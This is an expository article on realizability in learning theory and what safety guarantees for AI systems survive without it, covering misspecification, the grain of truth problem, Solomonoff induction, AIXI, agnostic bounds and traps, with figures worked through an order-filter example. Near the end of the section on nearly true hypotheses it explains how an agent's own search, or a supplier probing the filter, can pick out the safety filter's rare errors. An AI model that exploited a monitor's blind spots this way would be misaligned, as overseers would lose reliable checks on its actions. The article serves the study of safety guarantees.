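# Realizability assumptions in learning-theoretic safety guarantees, and what remains without them

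## What does it mean to assume that the truth is in the hypothesis class?

In learning theory, a branch of computer science and statistics, researchers prove what a program can infer from data and how much data it needs. Many of their theorems assume *realizability*, which means that one of the descriptions of the world that the program can consider is exactly true. Researchers who try to prove that an AI system will behave safely often make the same assumption, whether the system has to learn about its environment, a person it imitates, or what that person wants. How much we can learn about a real system from such a proof depends partly on whether the assumption holds for that system.

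Suppose a company lets a software agent place orders, and a second program, a filter, must predict which orders a human supervisor would forbid. The filter is the *learner*. Its *data* are past orders and the supervisor's verdicts on them. Its *hypothesis class* is the set of rules it can consider, here the thousand rules of the form "forbid every order above c dollars", where c is a whole number from 1 to 1,000. A *loss* assigns a number to each prediction according to how bad it is. The simplest loss is 1 for a wrong prediction and 0 for a right one, but a designer may want to assign a much larger loss to allowing a forbidden order than to blocking a harmless one. A Bayesian learner also has a *prior*, a set of weights on the hypotheses that sum to 1. As verdicts come in, it raises the weights of the hypotheses that made them probable and lowers the rest. The updated weights are its *posterior*.

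### Three forms of the assumption

*Understanding Machine Learning* (Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David, 2014) defines realizability for yes-or-no predictions as the existence of a hypothesis in the class with zero error. Error is the probability of a wrong prediction on a new input, so a hypothesis still qualifies if it is wrong only on inputs that never occur.

Their proof uses realizability to ensure that at least one rule in the class fits all m past verdicts, so the learner can pick a rule that does. A rule with error above ε fits m independent verdicts with probability at most (1 − ε)^m, which is no more than e^(−εm). Summing over the |H| rules in the class, the chance that any such rule fits all m verdicts is at most |H|e^(−εm). This bound falls to δ once m reaches ln(|H|/δ)/ε. For the thousand price limits, with ε and δ both at 1%, that is 1,152 verdicts.

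A yes-or-no rule cannot fully describe a supervisor who gives different verdicts on the same request. If the supervisor forbids a $300 order four times out of five, every such rule makes mistakes. The hypotheses then have to be probability distributions over verdicts, and realizability means that the true distribution is one of them. *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021) assumes this about the *demonstrator*, the person or policy that an imitating program copies, and explains the assumption as "the imitator can conceive of the demonstrator".

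The Bayesian form of the assumption requires the truth to have positive prior weight. Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, state it for an agent's environment and note that game theorists call the same property a "grain of truth". In a countable class where every member gets some weight, as in Cohen and colleagues' setting, this is equivalent to the previous form. The two can differ in a continuous class. For example, if the prior is uniform over the probability that the supervisor forbids an order, the true value is in the class but, like any single value between 0 and 1, has zero weight. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, prove limits on the probability that an AI system's action does harm. They consider only countable classes and point out that their convergence argument fails outside them.

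### When the truth has a tiny prior weight

Requiring the true policy to have positive prior weight is a weak condition. Cohen and colleagues mention a prior that halves a policy's weight for each extra bit in the program that computes it, so every computable policy has positive weight. If the shortest program that reproduces the supervisor has 100 bits, which would make the supervisor remarkably simple, the supervisor's policy has a weight w of around 2^−100. Realizability holds, but the strength of a theorem's guarantee depends on how w enters the bound.

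Ordinary Bayesian prediction works well even when the true hypothesis has a small prior weight w. Its forecast is a weighted average over the hypotheses, so it gives any sequence of outcomes at least w times the probability that the truth gives it. Its total log-likelihood is therefore never more than ln(1/w) below the truth's. A learner that uses only its single most probable hypothesis has error bounds that grow like 1/w, as Cohen and colleagues note, and the bounds for their cautious imitator grow in effect like 1/w⁴.

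| Prior weight w of the truth | ln(1/w) | 1/w | 1/w⁴ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/1,000 | 6.9 | 1,000 | 10^12 |
| 2^−20 | 13.9 | about 1 million | about 10^24 |
| 2^−100 | 69.3 | about 10^30 | about 3 × 10^120 |

One of the harm bounds that Bengio and colleagues prove divides by δw, where δ is the tolerated chance that the bound fails. If w = 2^−20 and δ = 1%, a theory with posterior weight 1% that puts the probability of harm at 1% is enough to push the upper limit above 10,000. This limit is correct but useless, since a probability can never exceed 1. The paper acknowledges that dividing by δw could push the bound far above 1.

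Data can repair a small weight, at a speed that the *KL divergence* measures. This is the expected log-likelihood advantage of the true distribution over another, in nats (units of the natural logarithm). Say the supervisor forbids a certain kind of order with probability 0.8, and a rival hypothesis puts it at 0.5. Each time the supervisor forbids one, the truth gains ln(0.8/0.5) = 0.470 on the rival. Each time the supervisor allows one, the truth loses ln(0.5/0.2) = 0.916. The average is 0.8 × 0.470 − 0.2 × 0.916, or about 0.193 nats per verdict. (If the rival declared a ban impossible, the divergence would be infinite, since a single ban would refute it.)

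With independent observations, the log of the ratio of the truth's posterior weight to the rival's rises by this divergence per observation, on average. If the truth starts with weight 2^−20 and the rival holds nearly all the rest, the truth starts 13.9 nats behind and needs roughly 72 verdicts to reach equal weight. If the rival instead assigns a probability of 0.75, the divergence is only 0.007 nats and the truth needs about 2,000 verdicts.

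Cohen and colleagues make an informal argument along these lines for letting the demonstrator act alone for a while before the imitator starts. If half the models confidently predict the wrong action, one step nearly doubles the weight of the true model. In the worst case, the wrong models drop out one at a time and that weight hardly changes. Cohen and colleagues offer no remedy for this case.

### Assumptions that look similar

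In the earlier example of a supervisor who forbids exactly the orders above $200, the rule is in the filter's class, but several other things can still go wrong.

The orders may not be independent draws from one fixed distribution (*i.i.d.*, for "independent and identically distributed"). An opponent could choose each one to cause trouble. *Knows What It Knows* (Li, Littman and Walsh, 2008) studies the case where the target function is in the class but an opponent picks every input. Learning is often still possible. A filter that always sides with the majority of the limits not yet ruled out discards at least half of them with every mistake, so with a thousand limits it makes at most nine mistakes, whatever the opponent does. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) uses a general version of this result, in which a measure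 of the class's complexity replaces the nine. *Toward Efficient Agnostic Learning* (Kearns, Schapire and Sellie, 1994) does the reverse, giving up nearly all assumptions about the target but keeping the independent examples.

*Identifiability* means that enough data would single out the truth. It can fail even when the truth is in the hypothesis class. Bengio and colleagues compare a theory on which a variable indicates that harm has occurred with another on which it indicates that someone has recorded harm. As long as the recording works, both theories make the same predictions, so the ratio of their weights stays at its prior value. A filter would face the same problem if it had to decide whether the supervisor forbids fraudulent orders or orders that the fraud log flags. If the log had never been wrong, even a million verdicts would not distinguish the two rules.

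Suppose the supervisor applies the $200 limit but presses the wrong button 5% of the time. Krishnamurthy (2017) describes this as random classification noise in *Lecture 3*, a set of university course notes, meaning that the labelling rule is still in the class but each label is wrong with a fixed probability. Realizability then fails in the zero-error sense but holds in the distributional sense if the class includes "a $200 limit with 5% slips". Noise also means that the learner needs more data. If a coin's bias were visible, one look would be enough to learn how often it lands heads. From flips alone, the method of Li and colleagues needs ln(2/δ)/(2ε²) flips, which is 185 for an accuracy of ε = 0.1 and a failure probability of δ = 0.05.

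Noise in a finite sample can be hard to distinguish from error caused by a hypothesis class that does not contain the truth. A proof in *On Value Functions and the Agent-Environment Boundary* (2019) uses a class whose only member is the function that answers 1/2 to every input. That function is the best possible predictor if the labels are fair coin flips, but it is far off on every input if the labels follow a fixed rule with no pattern. When there are so many possible inputs that repeats are rare, no algorithm can tell these two cases apart much better than by guessing.

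The filter may also have too few verdicts to determine the limit. After three verdicts ($40 allowed, $150 allowed, $600 forbidden), every limit from $150 to $599 still fits. More verdicts would fix this problem, unlike the one with the fraud log.

### When no hypothesis is exact

Suppose now that only realizability fails. The supervisor forbids orders above $200 unless they come from a registered supplier. These orders make up 40% of the total, and at every price above $200, a quarter of the orders come from registered suppliers. The verdicts contain no errors, the orders are independent, and the filter has seen a million of them. Still, no price limit reproduces the supervisor's rule. This situation, in which no hypothesis in the class is exactly true, is called *misspecification*.

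The best limit is still $200, and it gives the wrong answer on 10% of orders. That 10% is the *approximation error*, the distance between the truth and the best hypothesis in the class. Its value depends on the definition used. Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David use the lowest error that any member of the class achieves, including the error that noise makes unavoidable, while Krishnamurthy subtracts the unavoidable part. For the supervisor who has the right rule but slips 5% of the time, the first definition gives 5% and the second gives zero, so only the second isolates misspecification.

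Without this assumption, a learner can still have an *agnostic guarantee*, which is that it will do nearly as well as the best rule in the class, however good or bad that rule is. If the best rule is wrong on 10% of orders and the margin is 1 percentage point, the filter would be wrong on at most 11%. Kearns and colleagues compare the learner with the best rule in a "touchstone" class, which can differ from the set of rules the learner may output.

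When a learner acts while it learns, the usual measure of performance is *regret*, its total loss minus that of a stated comparator. If a filter errs on 130 of 1,000 orders and the best price limit errs on 100, the filter's regret is 30. If realizability holds and the comparator is perfect, regret equals the number of mistakes the learner makes. Otherwise, regret leaves out the comparator's mistakes, such as the 100 in this example.

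Low regret under every hypothesis in the class also does not guarantee low regret outside it. *Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism*, a forum post, gives an example in which an agent has two actions, one of which always has a higher loss. In all of the agent's hypotheses, each observation is random, with probabilities that depend only on the action just taken. The agent's policy is to take the higher-loss action as long as the observations alternate 0, 1, 0, 1, and to switch permanently to the other action once the pattern breaks. A long alternation is very improbable under every hypothesis, so the policy's expected regret is tiny. But if the observations in fact always alternate, the agent takes the higher-loss action forever.

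### From average error to every error

The standard aim in this field is for regret to grow more slowly than time, so that the average loss per decision approaches the comparator's. A filter with a regret of 100 over 10,000 orders does well by that standard, though one of those hundred orders might empty the company's accounts. According to Plaut and colleagues, nearly all of learning theory assumes, openly or not, that a learner can recover from any error. They object that a self-driving car cannot make up for a crash, however well it drives afterwards. In *Learning When Not to Learn*, Plaut (2025) makes the same objection to optimism, the common strategy of trying whatever might turn out well.

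In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024), the payoff in each round is the chance of avoiding catastrophe in that round, and the learner tries to maximize the product of the payoffs. If that chance is 99.9% in every round, the average payoff is high, but the product over 10,000 rounds is below 1 in 20,000. Plaut and colleagues therefore require the total regret, and not only the average, to go to zero as the planned number of rounds grows. Total regret can't fall during a run (at least if the mentor is optimal), so the learner has to be more careful from the start when the run will be longer.

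A safety guarantee limits each error or the probability of a single disaster. In the framework of Li and colleagues, a learner may answer "I don't know" a limited number of times, but one inaccurate answer makes the whole run a failure. Bengio and colleagues prove a limit on harm that holds, with high probability, at all time steps simultaneously. Such guarantees are much more vulnerable to misspecification than guarantees about averages. An approximation error of 0.1% adds 0.1% to an average error, which most people could accept. But a guarantee that covers every order may fail if the best hypothesis is wrong on just one.

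Realizability does not make a learner safe by itself. Plaut and colleagues describe a "Heaven or Hell" problem, in which one of two actions leads to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever. Suppose the hypothesis class contains both possible worlds, each with prior weight 1/2. Realizability then holds, but an agent without help still has to guess which action to take, because Hell is a *trap*, a situation whose harm nothing can undo. Asking a supervisor solves this only if the supervisor knows which action leads to Heaven. The same paper notes that realizability puts the supervisor's policy in the class but does not guarantee that the policy is good. A filter that predicts its supervisor perfectly will therefore approve any ruinous order that the supervisor would have approved.

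## Why might all of an agent's hypotheses be false?

The price limits in the last example failed because none of them could mention registered suppliers. A designer could add rules that do, and keep adding rules in the hope of reaching a class that must contain the truth. Reaching such a class may be impossible for a program that acts in the world, because it is part of the world it has to describe and other agents may be learning about it.

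### The argument from size

Demski and Garrabrant contrast two kinds of agent. Someone playing a video game is outside the game and could in principle hold all of it in mind. A robot is *embedded*, meaning that it is part of the environment it tries to predict and change. The argument that an embedded agent's hypotheses are all false has three premises:

1. The agent is part of the world.
2. A model of the world in every detail therefore describes the agent in every detail, including the model that the agent holds.
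3. The agent cannot hold such a model and compute with it, since the model would be at least as big as the whole agent.

A Bayesian agent is worse off still, as it needs room for every world it considers possible.

The first premise is true of any program that runs on a physical computer. The second matters less for narrow tasks. The order filter's hypotheses describe only the supervisor's verdicts, so they can leave out the filter as long as the verdicts do not depend on it. But if the supervisor gets stricter about whatever the filter has been letting through, the true distribution of verdicts depends on the filter's own predictions. Demski and Garrabrant give an extreme case in which someone maps an unfinished road, and the builders will look at the map and deliberately build the road differently. More paper would not help the mapmaker, because any map would be wrong once the road was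 built.

The third premise is weak if it is only about storage, because a short text can determine a vast world. Demski and Garrabrant grant that a small agent might know the exact physics and starting conditions of its universe and still be unable to work out more than rough consequences. Even so, a Bayesian agent can update a hypothesis only if it can compute the probability of the latest observation under that hypothesis. Otherwise, it doesn't know how much weight to add or remove.

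Learning does not always require such computations, as an example in a comment on the forum post *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment* shows. A learner must find out which of two functions someone is using to label networks of points. One function gives the size of the largest group of points that are all linked to each other, and the other gives the size of the largest group with no links between them. Both are very hard to compute for large networks. But the learner can tell them apart by asking for the label of a network of 50 points in which every pair is linked, which is 50 under the first function and 1 under the second.

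The reply in the same thread is that such cases are contrived, and that a class people can specify in practice and a program can feasibly learn is extremely unlikely to contain an exact description of the universe. The argument is now a judgement of plausibility rather than a proof. It is hard to dispute for the universe as a whole, but some narrow tasks may well have an exact description in a class of manageable size.

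### Alice and Bob

Even in a very simple world, all of an agent's hypotheses can be false if the world contains another learner. *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* (Kosoy and Pathak, 2026) describes two players, Alice and Bob, who know the rules of their game but not each other's strategies. Each assumes that the other's strategy belongs to a class H. But a strategy that achieves low regret against everything in H may not itself be in H. If Bob uses such a strategy and it is outside H, all of Alice's hypotheses about him are false. The *grain of truth problem* is to find a large and natural class that contains strategies with low regret against everything in the class.

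*A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, 2016) gives a small class of this kind for the repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which defecting always gives a player a better result in the current round, but both players do better if both cooperate than if both defect. The class H contains every strategy of the form "cooperate until round t or until the other player defects, then defect forever", along with the version that never defects first. A Bayesian player with any prior over H cooperates until an imminent defection looks likely enough and then defects forever, which is also a strategy in H. If tit-for-tat, which cooperates first and then copies the opponent's last move, is added to H, the best strategy against the enlarged class is no longer in it. For instance, a player who might be facing tit-for-tat may have reason to offer cooperation again after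 a run of mutual defection, and no strategy in the class does so.

Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer proved in 1993 that, under certain conditions, players whose beliefs contain a grain of truth eventually play close to an *ε-Nash equilibrium*, in which no player could gain more than ε by switching strategy. Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2025) list the conditions in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*. The players repeat one game forever, know their own payoffs and see each other's actions. Each holds independent beliefs about the others' strategies and plays a best response to those beliefs. Finally, each player's beliefs must give positive probability to every event that can really happen, which a grain of truth ensures.

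John Nachbar showed in 1997 and 2005 why a suitable class is hard to find. His result concerns repeated games in which no action is always at least as good as the others and in which it is a disadvantage to move first. Matching pennies is an example: both players show heads or tails, and Alice wins if the coins match while Bob wins if they differ. In such games, no class can meet all four of these conditions:

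- The players learn to predict each other.
- The class stays the same under simple changes to its strategies, such as renaming the actions.
- For every randomizing strategy, the class contains a deterministic one that only ever takes actions to which the first gives more than some fixed probability.
- Each player always has a nearly best response within the class.

In matching pennies, acting rationally conflicts with being predictable, because a deterministic player whom the opponent has learned to predict loses every round, which is far from a best response. Dean Foster and Peyton Young added in 2001 that small random changes to the payoffs are enough to prevent players from both acting rationally and learning to predict each other. After such changes, two actions almost never have exactly equal value, so a rational player never randomizes.

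### Reflective oracles

In Leike and colleagues' solution, every player has access to an *oracle*, an imaginary device that answers questions no ordinary program can. The questions have the form "does program T output 1 with probability greater than p?", and T may itself consult the oracle. T could therefore ask whether it outputs 1 with probability greater than 1/2 and then do the opposite of what the answer implies, which would make any fixed answer false. A *reflective* oracle avoids this contradiction by answering yes or no at random, with equal chances. T then outputs 1 with probability exactly 1/2, and the definition allows any answer when the probability equals p.

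The class consists of everything that a randomizing program can do with this oracle. This includes a Bayesian mixture over the class. It also includes a best response to the mixture, since a player can ask the oracle which of two actions has the higher value and let it randomize when they tie. The class therefore contains the Bayesian players who use it as their hypothesis class. Nachbar's theorem does not apply because some of the class's randomizing strategies have no deterministic counterpart, which violates the third condition. Foster and Young's argument does not apply either, because it needs payoffs that vary by arbitrary real numbers, while this class is countable.

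Leike and colleagues also study players who do not know the game, and find that a grain of truth is then not enough. In their example, one player of matching pennies repeats heads, heads, tails, and the other always shows heads. The second player wins only a third of the rounds and could easily do better. Both players' priors give the truth positive weight, but they also give a high probability to any deviation leading to zero reward forever, so neither player ever tries anything else.

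*Thompson sampling* avoids this deadlock. The player samples an environment from its posterior, acts optimally for that environment for a while, and then samples again. In any computable game, if all players do this, the probability that each is within ε of a best response converges to 1. This is a weak safety guarantee because it compares the player with the best that anyone could still do after what has already happened. In the "Heaven or Hell" problem, an agent that has tried the wrong action counts as optimal from then on, because every policy does equally badly in Hell.

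Wyeth and colleagues, two of whom co-wrote the 2016 paper, acknowledge that it did not correctly state or prove a solution to Kalai and Lehrer's original problem, in which purely Bayesian players know the game. They supply a solution by constructing a strategy inside the class. For any given member of the class, this strategy gives every course of play at least a fixed fraction of the probability that the member gives it. Players who use this strategy as their prior over opponents meet Kalai and Lehrer's conditions, so they converge to approximate equilibrium. The strategies are also *limit-computable*, which means that a program can produce a series of guesses that approach the right answer, though nobody can tell in general when a guess is close.

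This requires all the players to use the same oracle, a strong assumption that Wyeth and colleagues find hard to justify. They speculate that it might suit members of a common culture or parts of a single mind. The players also need unlimited computing power. Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025), in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, use reflective oracles for agents that predict their own actions along with everything else, so that the hypotheses include the agent, as premise 2 requires. These agents are idealized in the same way. Kosoy and Pathak consider the grain of truth problem still open, probably because they want a "natural" class of hypotheses, and instead use hypotheses that describe only part of the world.

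### A class of all computable worlds

A common response is to make the hypothesis class as large as possible. *Solomonoff induction*, which Ray Solomonoff proposed in 1964, is in its simplest form a Bayesian mixture over every probability distribution that a program can compute. If the world is computable, the class includes the true distribution, the mixture gives it positive weight, and the mixture's predictions converge to the true probabilities.

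In *Solomonoff induction*, Sterkenburg (2026) says the premise that nature is computable is hard to evaluate. The premise may not matter much for prediction, because the ln(1/w) limit on a Bayesian forecaster's extra log loss holds on any sequence, even when the forecaster is compared with any computable predictor instead of the truth. It matters more for choosing actions. AIXI, a theoretical agent Marcus Hutter proposed in 2000, chooses actions by their expected reward under the same kind of Bayesian mixture. According to Demski and Garrabrant, the known proofs that AIXI or its variants act optimally all assume realizability.

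A larger problem is that the mixture is not in its own class. The proof goes back to an argument that the philosopher Hilary Putnam published in 1963. For any computable predictor, a program can build a sequence of zeros and ones by running the predictor at each step and choosing a digit to which the predictor assigns a probability of at most 1/2. This sequence is computable, and the predictor never succeeds on it, so no computable predictor eventually succeeds on every computable sequence. The mixture does, so it cannot be computable.

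Solomonoff and Leonid Levin widened the class to include programs that may stop producing output. The mixture over this wider class does belong to it. But a prediction is the ratio of two of the mixture's probabilities, and Sterkenburg shows that these ratios are only limit-computable, which makes them harder to compute than the probabilities themselves. Moving to a class of limit-computable predictors does not help, since Putnam's argument also applies at that level and at every higher one.

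AIXI, too, is harder to compute than the environments it considers, so a world that contains AIXI is not among its hypotheses. In *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) examine a version that tries to predict its own actions and observations together. Even in a trivial environment where each observation repeats the action just taken, the probability this agent assigns to the correct observations falls to zero for some sequences of actions. An opponent chooses the actions in the proof, and Wyeth and Hutter do not know whether the agent would ever choose such a sequence itself. Rescaling the agent's beliefs so that they always sum to 1 prevents this failure in deterministic environments.

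A real program must also deliver its predictions on time, so it has to cut its computation short. If a computable rule decides when to stop, the result is a computable predictor, and Putnam's argument applies to it. The same problem arises on a small scale if the filter starts with equal weights on its thousand price limits, and the supervisor runs a copy of the filter and always gives the verdict to which the copy assigns the lower probability. Ten verdicts then rule out every limit, by the same halving argument as before. Ruling out a bigger class takes more verdicts, but a bigger class also makes the filter slower. If the filter tests a thousand programs that each take a second, a supervisor who runs a copy needs about a thousand seconds per verdict, far more than any program in the class may use.

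### Would a nearly true hypothesis be enough?

Few supervisors run a copy of the filter in order to contradict it. Someone who favours large, flexible hypothesis classes can accept everything above and reply that some hypothesis will be close enough to true that the difference does not matter.

A process can be more complex than the learner and still be easy to predict. *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* gives the example of sequences that begin with an arbitrarily complicated string and then continue with zeros forever, which a very simple predictor can learn. Larger hypothesis classes also avoid many of the failures of small ones. The post *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment* describes a learner that assumes independent flips of a coin with unknown bias, when the coin actually gives one head, two tails, four heads, eight tails and so on. At the end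 of each run, the learner assigns a probability of about 2/3 to the side that just came up, but the next run consists entirely of the other side. A class that included short programs would contain this pattern, and a learner could soon find it.

A large hypothesis class adds little to the learner's average loss. If a good hypothesis has a prior weight of only 2^−1000, the mixture's total log loss exceeds that hypothesis's by at most about 693 nats, which is less than 0.0007 nats per prediction over a million predictions. If the hypothesis is itself only 0.001 nats per prediction worse than the truth, the learner predicts very well.

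But an average shortfall of 0.001 nats per prediction adds up to 1,000 nats over a million predictions. Giving a probability of one in a million to a disaster that was certain adds 13.8 nats, so a learner could make this mistake 72 times without exceeding that average. A safety guarantee would have to bound the error on every decision that could do lasting harm. The bound could apply only to underestimates of harm, since a filter that overestimates harm only wastes money. It would also have to hold when people adapt to the learner and, where the learner infers what people want, cover its model of how they choose.

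The hardest part is that the agent's own search can select the filter's errors. Suppose the filter misjudges one possible order in a thousand, and the purchasing agent considers 10,000 orders before picking the one that looks best. The filter misjudges about ten of these. If one of the ten looks better than every sound order, the agent picks a misjudged order, even though the filter is right about 99.9% of the orders. A fraudulent supplier who can test offers against the filter could search for such errors deliberately.

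## What can a learner promise with no assumption about the truth?

A filter can have an agnostic guarantee even if its class contains no true rule, and some such guarantees hold for almost any supervisor. But the learner usually needs more data, and the guarantee covers only totals and averages.

### The price in data

For yes-or-no rules, the number of examples a learner needs depends on the class's *VC dimension* d, the largest number of inputs that the class can label in every possible way. The price limits have d = 1, because no limit forbids a $100 order and allows a $300 one. According to Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David's textbook, ignoring logarithmic factors, a learner needs on the order of d/ε examples to come within ε of the best rule if realizability holds, and d/ε² if it does not. With d = 10 and ε = 0.01, that is about 1,000 examples against 100,000. *Agnostic System Identification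 for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Ross and Bagnell, 2012) describes the same two rates for learned models of physical systems, where the error due to limited data typically shrinks like 1/√m with m examples, and like 1/m in ideal conditions.

The difference arises because a single mistake eliminates a rule under realizability. A rule that is wrong on 1% of orders will probably make a mistake within a few hundred orders, which proves that it is not the supervisor's rule. Without realizability, even the best rule makes mistakes, so the learner has to compare error rates. Suppose the best rule errs on 10% of orders and a rival errs on a different 11%. After 1,000 verdicts, the rival should have about 10 more mistakes, but chance typically moves this difference by about 14, so the rival looks better about a quarter of the time. After 100,000 verdicts, the expected difference is 1,000,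 and chance typically moves it by only about 145.

The same thing happens when an opponent picks the inputs and the learner must predict their labels one by one. *Agnostic Online Learning* (Ben-David, Pál and Shalev-Shwartz) measures a class by its *Littlestone dimension* d, the number of mistakes that an opponent can force on the best deterministic learner when some rule in the class is true. For the thousand price limits, d is nine. When a rule is true, each mistake by the best learner lowers the dimension of the surviving rules by at least 1, so it makes at most d mistakes. If no rule is true, a rule that has just failed may still be the best one, so the learner can only reduce its weight. Mistakes may then continue indefinitely, and the best achievable regret over T rounds is of order √(dT), up to logarithmic factors. For the price limits, the upper bound is √(½ ln(1,000) T), or 186 extra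 mistakes over 10,000 orders and 1,858 over a million.

Ben-David and colleagues also give a bound that connects the two cases. If the learner knows in advance that the best price limit will make at most M mistakes, it can keep its own expected mistakes below M + √(2M ln 1,000) + ln 1,000. The bound is about 144 for M = 100 and 7 for M = 0. Random noise weakens the guarantee much less than misspecification does. If the supervisor applies one of the limits but presses the wrong button 5% of the time, the learner's predictions differ from that limit's at most about 12 times in expectation, however many orders arrive.

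These regret bounds still assume that the supervisor decides on a verdict without seeing the filter's prediction. Thomas Cover pointed out in 1965 that otherwise no learner can guarantee low regret, even against a class of just two rules, "always allow" and "always forbid". A supervisor who contradicts every prediction makes the filter wrong every time, while one of the two rules is wrong at most half the time. The filter can avoid this problem by randomizing its predictions. A supervisor who runs a copy of the filter can then still make it wrong half the time, but only by giving verdicts that no price limit fits much better than the filter does.

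A learner that does not assume realizability may also need more labels even when the truth is in its class. *Practical, Provably-Correct Interactive Learning in the Realizable Setting* (Katz-Samuels, Mason and colleagues, 2021) studies learners that choose which labels to ask for. It constructs a class of rules on n inputs for which a learner that assumes realizability finds the true rule with about log n questions. Any learner that must also handle every other labelling needs about √n questions on some of the same problems. For a million inputs, that is roughly 14 against 1,000, ignoring constants. In a related problem, finding the best of n items, tolerating one wrong prediction by the best hypothesis can raise the number of questions from a constant to almost n. There is no such gap for simple thresholds like the price limits. Agnostic KWIK learning, in which the learner may also answer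 "I don't know", has drawbacks of its own.

### The mixture bound

The ln(1/w) limit on a Bayesian learner's extra log loss needs even fewer assumptions, as its short proof shows. The log loss on an outcome is −ln p, where p is the probability the learner gave that outcome. The product of these probabilities is the probability the learner gave the whole sequence x, so the total log loss is minus the logarithm of that probability.

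The learner's probability for x is the mixture M(x) = Σ w(ν)ν(x), where the sum runs over all hypotheses ν and w(ν) is the prior weight of each. No term is negative, so the sum is at least as large as any one of its terms: M(x) ≥ w(ν)ν(x). Taking logarithms and changing signs gives

−ln M(x) ≤ −ln ν(x) + ln(1/w(ν)).

The learner's extra loss compared with any hypothesis ν is therefore at most ln(1/w(ν)) on every sequence, and the derivation does not involve a true distribution. For a weight of 2^−100, the limit is 69.3 nats, however many predictions the learner makes.

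For the same reason, the bound does not guarantee predictions close to the truth. Suppose the supervisor alternates, forbidding the first order, allowing the second, and so on. The filter starts with equal weight on two hypotheses. Under one, the supervisor forbids each order independently with probability 60%, and under the other, with probability 40%. The mixture predicts a ban with probability 50% before every order that the supervisor forbids, and 52% before every order that the supervisor allows. After 1,000 orders, its total log loss is 714 nats, the same as that of either hypothesis. The filter has matched the best hypothesis in its class without learning anything about the supervisor's simple pattern.

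If the true distribution μ is in the class, we can substitute it for ν and average over sequences drawn from μ. The expected extra loss is then the sum over all steps of the KL divergence between μ's prediction and the mixture's. These divergences are never negative and their sum is at most ln(1/w(μ)), so they must shrink towards zero. If even the best hypothesis is slightly worse than the truth at every step, the bound on the sum grows without limit, so the mixture's predictions can stay wrong forever.

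Even when the class contains the truth, a bound of 69.3 nats allows five disasters that the mixture had each given a probability of one in a million.

### Disasters and traps

The regret bounds above count each mistake as 1. If the filter can lose up to $1 million on a single order, the bound is multiplied by $1 million, so over 10,000 orders it allows a regret of $186 million. The average regret per order eventually goes to zero, but the bound on it falls below $10 only after about 35 billion orders, and losses on the first few orders could bankrupt the company long before then.

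A trap is worse than a recoverable mistake because its harm continues and the learner cannot use what it has learned. The "Heaven or Hell" problem shows that no learner has low regret in every environment when traps are possible. The loss is 0 per round in Heaven and 1 per round in Hell. In the first environment, action A leads to Heaven and action B to Hell, and in the second the outcomes are swapped. The learner has seen nothing before its first action, so it takes A with the same probability p in both environments. The best policy for each environment goes straight to Heaven. Over T later rounds, the learner's expected regret is (1 − p)T in the first environment and pT in the second. These add up to T, so at least one of them is T/2 or more. More rounds or more hypotheses do not help, because both environments are still possible.

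Theorists usually respond by assuming that there are no traps. *Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism* lists some classes of environments that a learner can then master, such as worlds with finitely many states in which the agent can always get from any state to any other. But the same post gives an example in which no hypothesis contains a trap and the agent still loses for a long time. One action is slightly worse than the other, and the observations spell out a message in Morse code telling the agent to keep taking the worse action until a certain turn, when a long reward will follow. The reward never comes, and a new message appears with an apology and another promise. The agent believes each message because its prior makes such messages very unlikely unless the promise is true, and none of its hypotheses describes an environment that keeps making false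 promises. For certain priors, the policy that is optimal by the agent's own beliefs takes the worse action for most of its life.

### Agnostic reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning is learning to act from rewards. Researchers often avoid traps by dividing the agent's experience into episodes of H steps and resetting the world after each one. An agnostic learner receives a class of policies and tries to find one within ε of the best in the class, without assuming that the best one is good.

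In the worst case, the learner needs an impractical amount of experience. With two actions and 50 steps there are 2^50, or about 10^15, possible sequences of actions, and for some policy classes the learner can do little better than try them all. Jia, Li and colleagues (2023), in *When is Agnostic Reinforcement Learning Statistically Tractable?*, look for a property of the policy class that separates easy cases from hard ones. Their *spanning capacity* is the largest number of different state-action pairs that the policies in the class can reach at any one step, in any environment without randomness. A class can have billions of policies and still have a small capacity. For example, if every policy takes action 1 in one state of its own and action 0 everywhere else, the capacity is only H + 1, where H is the number of steps, because each policy can leave the all-zero path at most once.

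A high capacity makes learning slow because a reward may be at any one of the reachable pairs. Each episode visits only one pair at that step, so the learner has to search through them. If the learner has a simulator that it can set to any state, it needs at least on the order of C/ε² samples, where C is the capacity, and at most about H times as many, up to logarithmic factors.

Jia and colleagues prove that a small capacity is not enough for efficient learning when the learner, like a robot in the world, cannot rewind to an earlier state. Their hard environments contain a huge number of combination locks that each open only for the right sequence of actions. The learner almost never meets the same lock twice, so it cannot find the sequence by trial and error. They can guarantee efficient learning if the policy class also meets a "sunflower" condition, which requires a small core set of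 policies from which every other policy in the class departs only by way of a few states.

The learner can also reduce the search by asking an expert. Li's doctoral thesis, *Agnostic Reinforcement Learning* (2025), considers an expert who can say exactly how much reward would follow from any action if the expert took over afterwards. When the expert's policy is in the learner's class, an existing algorithm needs on the order of (H²A/ε²) ln(|Π|/δ) questions, where A is the number of actions, |Π| the number of policies and δ the probability of failure. This number does not depend on the spanning capacity. When the expert's policy is outside the class, Li sketches a proof that for some classes the learner needs at least on the order of C questions to the expert, or as many samples from a simulator.

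With 30 steps, two actions, 2^29 policies, ε = 1/4 and δ = 5%, the learner needs about 670,000 questions if the expert is in the class and may need around 500 million if not, ignoring constants.

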